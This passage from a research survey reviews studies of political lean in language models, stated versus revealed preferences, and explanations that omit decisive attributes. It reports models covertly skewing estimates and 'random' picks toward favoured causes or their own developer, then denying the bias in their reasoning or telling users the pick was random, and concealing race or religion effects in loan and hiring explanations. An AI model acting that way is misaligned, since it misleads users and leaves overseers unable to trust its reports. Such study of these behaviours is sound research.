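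Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. This is weaker evidence than the change in the average, because it comes from eight models that all had similar questionnaire positions. The study still makes it doubtful that a model with a left-wing questionnaire score will make left-wing decisions.

### Writing for both sides

People ask models for essays more often than for votes. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same writing request for both subjects in each of 50 opposing pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. When asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms it attributed to the religion, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack".

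Another model then scored the responses on framing, or how evenly they treated the two subjects in tone and emphasis, and on helpfulness, or how fully they did what the user asked. Phan and colleagues also ran an even-handedness test published in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which checks whether a model helps both sides of a dispute to a similar degree.

| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
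| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini did well on Anthropic's test but much worse on framing, so a model can help both sides and still write about them differently. OpenAI's test, also from 2025, measures five kinds of bias in single responses but, according to Phan and colleagues, does not compare how much the model helps each side. Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's 2026 even-handedness instructions for Claude, which made the framing more even but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

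The low framing scores don't show that the models lean left, because the score measures unevenness in either direction. The subjects are also not matched pairs. Obama and Reagan, for example, had different records, so an accurate writer would not criticise them in the same terms. Phan and colleagues call their second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it is an average over all responses, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as one that partly helped both.

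Phan and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they were neutral, but they describe two other tests of partisan choices. In one, by Potter and others, 18 models favoured Biden over Trump, more strongly after instruction tuning. In the other, by Huff and Lucas, models more readily classified an invented incident as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when they were Christian or left-wing. A general left-wing lean might explain the difference between right-wing and left-wing perpetrators, but not the one between Muslims and Christians.

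Other embedded tasks show how hard it is to isolate a political attitude. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' "neutral" summaries of 1,018 political news reports with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's summaries were more similar to both sides' coverage than other models' were, but it may simply have summarised better. When Debevc and colleagues had models play political roles, Gemma 3 12B's economic score went from −7.42 as a Marxist to 6.94 as a supporter of free markets, but the roles had only a modest effect on which posts the models classified as hate speech.

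### When a model can answer "it depends"

A forced choice can also create a gap where none exists. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. For the direct answer, they asked which of two values should generally take priority. For the embedded choice, the models decided what to do in 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions that different values supported. The researchers ranked the values by how often each one won and compared the two rankings using

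ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is 16 and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means that the order is the same, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

When the models had to choose in both the general questions and the dilemmas, ρ varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then added two options, "equal" and "it depends", to the general questions only. Llama's ρ rose to about 0.7, which means that a value's position typically differed between the two rankings by fewer than four places, down from about six. ρ also rose for most of the other models. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers to the general questions were now neutral, and the remaining answers predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas better.

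This can remove a gap between what a model says and what it chooses. For example, a researcher might ask a model ten versions of a question about whether privacy or truthfulness matters more, then give it ten dilemmas in which the two conflict.

| Task | Privacy | Truthfulness | It depends | Privacy's share of decided answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General question, forced choice | 8 | 2 | – | 80% |
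| General question, neutral option | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| Dilemmas, forced choice | 5 | 5 | – | 50% |

When forced to choose, the model seemed to favor privacy in its stated answers but not in its practical decisions, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap was zero when the model could choose a neutral option. The model had no general priority, and perhaps it picked privacy so often only because privacy came first in the question.

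If the model had chosen privacy in nine of the ten dilemmas, the neutral option would have the opposite effect. The model's forced answers (80% for privacy) would look consistent with its choices (90%), but by answering "it depends" it would claim a neutrality that its choices contradict. Studies of race and gender look for this kind of gap, and a forced general question would hide it.

When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, ρ fell to around zero or below for many models. This doesn't mean the gap widened, because they left neutral answers out of the rankings. Some models, including versions of Mistral's 8B model, were neutral in nearly every dilemma, so their rankings depended on the few decisions that remained. As with ties between job applicants, an apparent preference can disappear when a model doesn't have to choose. But models may also give neutral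 answers because they were trained to avoid commitment, and an assistant that has to act can't always stay neutral.

Gu and colleagues compared models' answers about general principles with their decisions in concrete cases. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would have a self-driving car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two people instead of five. The researchers count the second decision as a deviation, but the model could only answer yes or no to the general question, so it could not say that the numbers matter.

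Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, despite the forced format, but made choices in the concrete cases. Gu and colleagues excluded it because they couldn't tell which principle it endorsed. The exclusion was reasonable for their measure, but it removed the model that came closest to denying a preference and then showing one.

### Is there an opinion to find?

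Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may be a product of forced choice. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model gave balanced overviews. On this view, a model that presents both sides when it can has no hidden lean, and its forced answers happen to match what the questionnaires count as left-wing.

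Training experiments give another reason to doubt that the scores measure an opinion. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models on eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. Neutral text changed the models' Political Compass scores about as often as political text did, whereas people don't usually change their politics after reading something unrelated to it.

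The opposing view is that the strength of the lean varies but its direction is too consistent to be an accident. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass by citing a 2024 study in which Rozado found that models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. Faulborn and colleagues still found a lean when models could give neutral answers in their own words, so forced choice can't be the whole explanation. Barmettler's comparison with members of parliament avoids relying on the Political Compass's definition of the centre. That definition dates from 2001 and may not match the average voter in any country.

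The evidence that models lean in a consistent political direction is stronger than the evidence for any exact score, at least for larger tuned models answering questionnaires. An exact score mostly describes a model under one set of instructions. The referendum results are a reason not to assume the lean carries over into decisions.

What a model presents as neutral may also lean politically. Debevc and colleagues told models to answer the Political Compass as a centrist. Gemma 3 27B's answers became more moderate in tone but mostly kept the same positions. It chose a "strongly" option for 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its economic answers still pointed left, compared with 71% before.

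## Estimates, tie-breaks and advice that favour what the model values

A user who asks for an estimate or a random pick, unlike one who asks a political question, doesn't want an opinion, so any lean in the reply works against the request. *Value Leakage* (July 2026) reports experiments that tested for such leans, towards a charitable cause or the model's own developer rather than a race or gender. The researchers call this kind of lean value leakage, and they call it covert if a user who took the model's words at face value would believe the answer was unbiased.

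### A bet that depends on an estimate

In the main experiment, the user asks the model for its single most accurate estimate of a number that is hard to check, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the two will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swaps the causes, so that a low estimate helps the good one. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median answer to the question without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignores the bet should favour the good cause half the time.

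Averaging the two versions removes the effect of the threshold itself. Suppose that reading the figure of 30 million makes a model guess higher, so that 60% of its estimates exceed the threshold whichever cause benefits. Its estimates then fall on the good side 60% of the time in one version and 40% in the other, and the average of 50% correctly shows no bias. If they instead fall there 95% and 85% of the time, the average is 90%, which the threshold's effect can't explain. The share of biased answers, by the formula given earlier for random picks, is then 2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.8. Of 100 answers, 80 are biased and half of the other 20 reach the good side by chance.

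The formula makes the simplifying assumption that every biased answer lands on the good side. A bias that nudged every estimate slightly would influence all 100 answers but could still give a score of 0.2. The score is a good measure of how strongly a model leans, but it doesn't count the answers that the bet influenced.

Across nine such questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, which means 58% of its estimates were on the good side.

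In one run of the giraffe question, an estimate below the threshold of 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 450 spots on each of 120,000 giraffes, or 54 million, then slightly reduced the number of giraffes and got 52.6 million. Lowering the number of spots to 400 gave 48 million, which it said was its honest answer however the question was framed. It then tried 350 spots and got about 41 million, which it called "probably my most honest number". It settled on 300 spots, which gave 36 million, just under the threshold.

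Nobody knows how many spots a giraffe has on average, so 36 million is a reasonable estimate and this run alone proves nothing. The evidence comes from many runs, in which Claude Opus 4.7's estimates tended to rise during its reasoning when a high number helped the good cause and fall when a low number did.

The model may have been trying to please the user, who had described one of the causes as good. To test this, the researchers let the estimate decide whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so trying to please the user may explain part of the effect. A bet in which the user hoped to fund something the model disliked would better separate this explanation from the model's own preferences.

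### What the models disclosed

The researchers looked for denials of bias in the models' chains of thought, rather than asking the models whether they would skew an estimate to benefit charity. Another model classified each chain of thought as admitting bias, mentioning a possible bias, denying bias or not mentioning it.

No single answer can be shown to be biased, so they matched these labels to the biased answers in the way most favourable to the model. As an example with invented labels, suppose again that 90 of 100 answers are on the good side, which implies that 80 are biased.

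| Label of the reasoning | Answers on the good side | Counted as biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits bias | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions a possible bias | 10 | 10 |
| No mention | 5 | 5 |
| Denies bias | 55 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 80 |

At least 45 of the denials must be false, because the other labels can account for only 35 of the 80 biased answers.

A large share of the bias in Claude models came with false denials. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 disclosed much more of their bias. In one run, Qwen3.6 wrote that it should aim above a threshold of 16.5 million to support the good cause, and answered 27 million. The replies that users see disclosed less of the bias than the reasoning did, and mostly left it out.

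For most commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. They obtained the full reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8, and it was less candid than the summaries. It almost always contained a denial of bias and never an admission. The summaries sometimes linked the revised estimate to the threshold when the full reasoning probably didn't.

A false denial isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may intend to be accurate and be unable to detect that it isn't. Claude repeatedly referred to the threshold, though, which makes this failure striking. The researchers also suggest that training may have penalised admissions of bias.

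### Picking an activity "completely at random"

In the tie-break test, models rated 100 leisure activities that friends might do in Los Angeles, from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). In separate conversations, a user named two of the activities and asked the model to pick one at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

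A model that picked its favourite in 55% of pairs could still show a high correlation if it consistently leaned towards the activities it rated highly. Its biased share would be only 10%, so the correlation doesn't mean that 82% of the picks were biased.

The researchers also gave the models tools that could have made the choice random. One returned the current time to a millionth of a second, so a model could decide in advance that an even last digit meant the first option. GPT-5.5 used this tool every time, but the correlation was still 0.53 because it often chose the rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5, also chose its rule after seeing the time. In one run, it said an even number meant the climb. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule that selected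 the climb. With a coin-flip tool, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14, probably because "heads" has an obvious meaning, which leaves less room to adjust the rule.

Models mostly told the user that the pick was random, even when their reasoning showed them deliberately choosing the activity they preferred. A lack of self-knowledge doesn't explain those cases well. The picks agree with the ratings but not with the claim of randomness.

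The preference ratings may partly reflect what a model considers good for the user. When the researchers asked models to rate that separately, the preference ratings usually predicted the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this possibility.

### Advice about the model's own developer

In a more realistic test, the user is considering an investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models were neutral about OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models interpreted the question as one about the named company's prospects, which would make its identity relevant. This largely explains Gemini's lean but not Claude's. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest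 but not whether it had affected the estimate.

A model can also favour an option through the facts it selects. In another test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer and asked for research on how much interest matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is relevant in both cases, so a user who saw only one reply could not detect the bias. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models did so less than 1% of the time.

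The researchers warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude, so the choice of tasks probably makes Claude look worse. A low score is also ambiguous, because GPT models may have no preference for OpenAI or may have one and keep it out of their advice. The order of the models also changes between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most biased models in the donation bet, but at its highest reasoning setting it showed no bias in the tie-breaks, while GPT-5.5 did.

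### Where stated preferences predict conduct

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences stated in one conversation carry over to other tasks. They asked five unnamed leading models which recipient they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

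These figures show that the preferences are stable, but the tasks are close to the original question. The prompt about pairs also stated that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Refusals are more informative because they look neutral. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. One model cited neutrality in about nine in ten of its refusals, yet its refusals still followed its preferences. But the less preferred recipients may also be more controversial, and a model trained to avoid controversy would produce the same pattern even if it had no preference among recipients.

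The connection nearly disappeared when the task had nothing to do with the recipient. Models answered reading-comprehension questions after the user said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two of the five did better for recipients they preferred, but for one of these, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Another model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they tested too few cases to detect a small one. An exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* did find that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

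Wang and colleagues studied choices that determined what the model had to do next, and didn't ask separately for stated preferences. They let 20 models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative. They then generated questions that called for similar essays and had the models choose between these and real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on the free writing. What models write about freely therefore predicts what they choose. However, the new questions were machine-written, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general.

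### Trusting experts, betting on algorithms

When asked directly, the models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but they tended to bet on the algorithm. The bias is clearest in the trials where the human had the better record (90% correct, against 50% for the algorithm). The table shows how often models bet on the better predictor, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

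| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models of 2024 still bet on the algorithm more than two-thirds of the time. They did well when the algorithm was better, so difficulty reading the records doesn't fully explain their errors. When both predictors were algorithms with neutral labels, the models as a group showed no consistent preference for either. By January 2026, the remaining advantage for algorithms was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

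This test can identify a mistake without assumptions about what the models value, because the records show which bet is better. It doesn't establish why the models made the mistake. They may have favoured algorithms, or they may have associated the word "algorithm" with accurate prediction.

### Inferring a value without circularity

Saying that Claude favours Anthropic because it values Anthropic explains nothing if the favouritism is the only evidence for the value. Most of the tests in *Value Leakage* are open to this objection, because the researchers inferred the values from how well they explained the answers. For example, bias was among the highest in a version of the bet where the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. It is easy to think of a value, such as kindness or modesty, that fits whichever side a model favours.

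One solution is to measure the value separately, as the tie-break test did with its ratings. But the separate measure has to differ enough from the choice. Asking a model which charity it prefers and which one a user should support is almost asking the same question twice. The reading questions are a more independent test, and the preferences predicted very little there.

A value inferred from one task can be tested on another. If Claude favours Anthropic in the investment question, it should also do so in the job advice, and it did. This supports the inference, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had made the prediction before trying the tasks on Claude. They also point to the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which discusses the company's mission and commercial success. But the constitution also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests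 when helping users, so it would have been compatible with either result.

Even with several choices to go on, a researcher needs to know what the model believed. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease to which it gives a probability p, and it is minimising the expected cost of mistakes. The diagnosis then implies

cost of a missed case / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

If the model makes the diagnosis when p is 20%, it must weight a missed case more than four times as heavily as a false alarm. When p is 50%, the same diagnosis shows only that it gives a missed case more weight.

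Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for the probability and the decision separately. Models diagnosed patients, ruled out the disease or deferred the decision, and the researchers estimated how bad each outcome had to be to best explain these choices. Those estimates matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The models' own answers about how bad each outcome was matched only 24% to 60%.

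That comparison favours the estimated costs, because the researchers derived those costs from the same decisions the costs were meant to explain. Some models also deferred nearly every case, and assuming a low cost of deferring is enough to explain that.

Predicting the effect of a new instruction is a fairer test. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, and used the models' earlier choices to predict how much this instruction would improve their decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. A second prediction reached 0.91, but it was partly circular because it used costs estimated from the new decisions.

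The method failed when the researchers instead gave the models the true probability of disease. The correlation was −0.26, so the predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. Giving the models a probability also made them less likely to defer, so the costs inferred from one prompt did not describe their choices under another.

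## Whether explanations mention the attribute that changed the decision

In the donation bet, models often denied a bias that their estimates showed. Researchers can similarly test a model's explanations of its decisions about people by changing one attribute of a person and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues did an early version of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They inserted subtle biases into prompts and read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the reasoning misrepresented how the models had reached their answers. Turpin and colleagues also added weak evidence about each person to ambiguous questions from BBQ, and found that models could use this evidence to justify a choice based on a stereotype.

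Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a compassionate 54-year-old man, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs, and one explanation was that only B was described as a problem solver. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 now chose A, the woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation cited her age and experience. No explanation in either version mentioned gender.

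To score explanations, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each piece of information in a question. One is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. The other is its effect on the answer:

effect = average of Σ P′(y) × log [P′(y) / P(y)]

where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability when only that information changes, and the average covers all the changed versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers. It is high when explanations mostly mention the things that matter most.

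One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but no explanation mentioned it. Their tasks had an effect of only 0.03, but every explanation mentioned them. The score was −0.34. However, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and often chose the man who was asking for help when the men's wealth was removed. The explanations mainly left out that GPT-4o avoided choosing when wealth was mentioned, so an unmentioned attribute isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice.

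Across 30 BBQ questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them. A model can also score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although wealth affected its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth.

### Searching for unmentioned attributes

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automatic search for such omissions in seven models across three tasks: 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

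To start the search, OpenAI's o3 read 30 sample inputs from each task, without seeing any decisions, and proposed attributes that might influence a decision. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. Changing only one attribute was hard. Versions meant to lengthen a résumé also added achievements, and replacing an elite university with a community college often lowered the level of the degree too. A third model checked for such confounds, and the researchers dropped 42% of the proposed attributes as a result.

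The model under test then decides on both versions. If the decisions differ, the pair is a flip. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used for matched pairs in their hiring audit, shows whether the flips favour one side more than chance would explain. In an invented example, 200 loan applications each have one version that mentions a minority religion and one that mentions a majority religion.

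| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority version approved | 120 | 24 |
| Minority version rejected | 10 | 46 |

The test compares the 24 flips in favour of the minority religion with the 10 against it:

χ² = (|24 − 10| − 1)² / (24 + 10) = 4.97

This is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, and the minority religion raises approval by 14 / 200, or 7 percentage points. But the search corrects for testing many attributes by dividing the 5% by the number tested. With 80 attributes, χ² would have to exceed about 11.7, so this result would fail.

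Finally, another model reads the reasoning for the flips and judges whether it cites the attribute as a reason. Calling the attribute irrelevant counts as citing it, but just repeating a fact from the application doesn't. The attribute counts as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of flips. The search also drops any attribute that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.

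The 30% rule can misclassify a model that discloses most of its bias, because some flips happen by chance. In the example, the 10 flips against the minority religion suggest that about 10 of the 24 in its favour also happened by chance, which leaves 14 that religion may have caused. If the model cited religion in 10 of those 14, religion would still count as unmentioned, because 10 is only 29% of all 34 flips.

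### Religion, ethnicity and good English

In the real loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as a minor one in the approved version.

The reported p-value implies roughly 350 flips in the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the majority one. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, or about 43. Even if all 43 were among the roughly 90 extra approvals for the minority religion, about half of those extra approvals didn't mention religion. Claude did omit religion from its explanations, but the 12.4% figure may exaggerate the extent of the omission.

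Ethnicity had a larger effect on Claude's loan decisions, favouring minority applicants by 6.0 points, but Claude cited it in only 1.7% of flips. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

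The table shows how many of the seven models had each unmentioned bias, with the range of effects in percentage points. A dash means the search found none.

| Favoured attribute | Hiring | Loans | University admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 3 models (2.6–6.0) |
| Black or another ethnic minority | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |
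| Minority religion | – | 1 model (3.7) | – |
| Good English | – | 3 models (2.1–4.8) | – |
| Formal tone | – | 2 models (3.3–4.4) | – |
| Spanish skills | 1 model (4.0) | – | – |

The researchers did not ask the models whether race, gender or religion should affect a decision. The results show that the models' explanations were incomplete, but they do not by themselves show a gap between what the models say and what they choose, because leaving out a reason is weaker evidence of such a gap than denying it.

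### Most attributes did appear in the reasoning

For the six models other than Grok, the paper's breakdown adds up to 49 significant attributes that the models did not mention and 679 that they disclosed. By this count, the models disclosed 93% of the attributes that affected their decisions. The true rate may be lower, because the search drops a disclosed attribute before testing whether its flips favour one side.

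Many of the attributes that models disclosed were also ordinary reasons for a decision. In one hiring test, living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points and appeared in the reasoning for every flip. In another, good English raised the rate by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. In the loan test, Gemma 3 12B favoured good English by 3.5 points and cited it in 1% of flips. Perhaps models cite an attribute when it sounds like a legitimate reason, as good English does for a job but not for a loan. The effect was also much smaller in the loan test, which could also explain why the model rarely cited it.

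Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned race much more often than the other models' did. They brought up applicants' likely minority status in 67.5% of ordinary university decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its admissions explanations included the remark that a minority applicant "adds diversity value". Its loan explanations sometimes noted an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. The search counts both kinds of remark as disclosure, although the second is closer to a denial that background affected the decision, and that denial could be false.

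On loans, *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports nearly identical disclosure rates for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length (97.0%), and a standard model built on the same base (97.2%). The QwQ-32B figure wrongly includes 25 attributes that another table in the paper lists as not significant, but excluding them only lowers it to 96%. By contrast, an earlier study by Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models.

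Karvonen and Marks checked the models' reasoning in their realistic hiring experiment with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. The standard prompt allowed only a sentence or two, which left little room for minor factors. But Claude 4 Sonnet could reason at length, and it still didn't acknowledge race or gender for any of the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped.

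One of those résumés described about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude considered the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude listed similar strengths but rejected him, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Every prompt included instructions against bias, which give a model a reason to avoid mentioning race or gender whether or not it follows them.

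### Concealment, lack of access or a small effect

An explanation may leave out the attribute that changed the decision because the model is concealing it, because the model has no access to what caused its decision, or because the attribute matters too little to be expected in any single explanation.

The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that too many things influence a decision for any explanation to list them all, and that we don't expect people to do so either. This is a reasonable defence when an attribute changes three decisions in a hundred, but gender had a 44-point effect in the case of the nurses, which is large enough to mention. GPT-3.5 chose candidate B 74% of the time when B was a woman and 30% when B was a man.

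A large effect can be hard to see if it is spread over many small steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined reasoning that reached a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers gave the model the same question without the hint, added the beginning of this reasoning, and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also reduced the model's use of "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, by 30%. Something similar may happen in the loan decisions, where the bias appears in how severely Claude judges the same debt.

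Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, suggest that models may omit such influences because mentioning them doesn't help them reach an answer. They also suggest that training could teach models to leave information out.

People can also lack access to what caused their choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about how such choices are made. A model that settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it could do the same. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned and reasoning models often settle on an answer before writing their reasoning when they work on analytical and commonsense problems.

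But models do have some access to what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for the features of a choice, such as a flat's ceiling height and natural light. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature, and their reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) says the experiment leaves open the possibility that the models learned facts about their preferences without being able to observe a decision as they make it.

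The evidence for concealment is weaker. When Gemma 3 27B was told to secretly favour certain loan applicants, it mostly kept the attribute out of its written reasoning, and the automatic search detected 34 of 40 such biases. This shows that a model can hide a bias when instructed to, but not that it does so otherwise. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found signs that models process race and gender internally while leaving them out of their written reasoning. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. An internal signal for race also doesn't show that the model could have reported how race influenced its decision.

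Three experiments could help to separate these explanations. The table gives the result that each explanation would predict.

| Experiment | Concealment | No access | Small effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask separately how much weight the model gives race and some harmless attributes | Accurate except for race | Inaccurate for all | Accurate, with a small weight for race |
| Say that naming race is allowed and carries no penalty | Mentions race more often | No more accurate about its influence | Little change |
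| Examine only pairs that flip in nearly every repeated run | Race still missing | Race still missing | Race mentioned more often |

Repeated runs would also remove most of the accidental flips that distort the 30% rule. Asking about the weights is the most direct test, and Plunkett and colleagues' method could supply harmless attributes for comparison. If a model answered inaccurately only about race, that still wouldn't prove concealment, because a model trained to say that it ignores race may repeat that answer whatever information it has about its own decisions.

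## What names, colleges and other cues really signal

Claude 4 Sonnet recommended an interview for Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, although only the name and pronouns on the résumé had changed. Race or gender may explain the different decisions, but a name can also suggest age, class, religion or country of origin, and a model may react to any of these. The model may also not associate the name with the race that the researchers meant it to signal.

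In New York birth records from 1994 to 2012, about 92% of children named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, surveyed nearly 7,900 people and found that they were less likely to perceive a name as Black if educated Black mothers favoured it. A researcher who picks such names to avoid suggesting poverty therefore also weakens the signal of race.

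Distinctively Black names are also fairly uncommon. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York in those years had one, so a model has probably seen less text about people with these names. Age is another confound. Johfre tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Researchers can't correct for this using birth records, because people's guesses about age matched the records poorly.

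### Names and perceived class

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have the most education and the highest incomes, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. In one survey, respondents on average placed White names between the middle and upper class, and Black names between the middle class and the lower or working class.

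In another survey, people also learned what degree the person had. They still assigned Black names a lower class when the degree came from a state university. The difference was considerably smaller for an Ivy League degree but did not disappear. A résumé lists education and jobs, so a name should reveal less about class there than in an aid appeal or a medical case. The surveys may also exaggerate the problem, because participants were told to think about class and employers are not.

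Butler and Homola defend the method in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, where they ran an audit with many aliases to test whether people respond to anything in a name besides race. Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that class signals did not influence its participants, but object that records of who has a name are a poor guide to what people assume about someone who has it.

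### How researchers validate names

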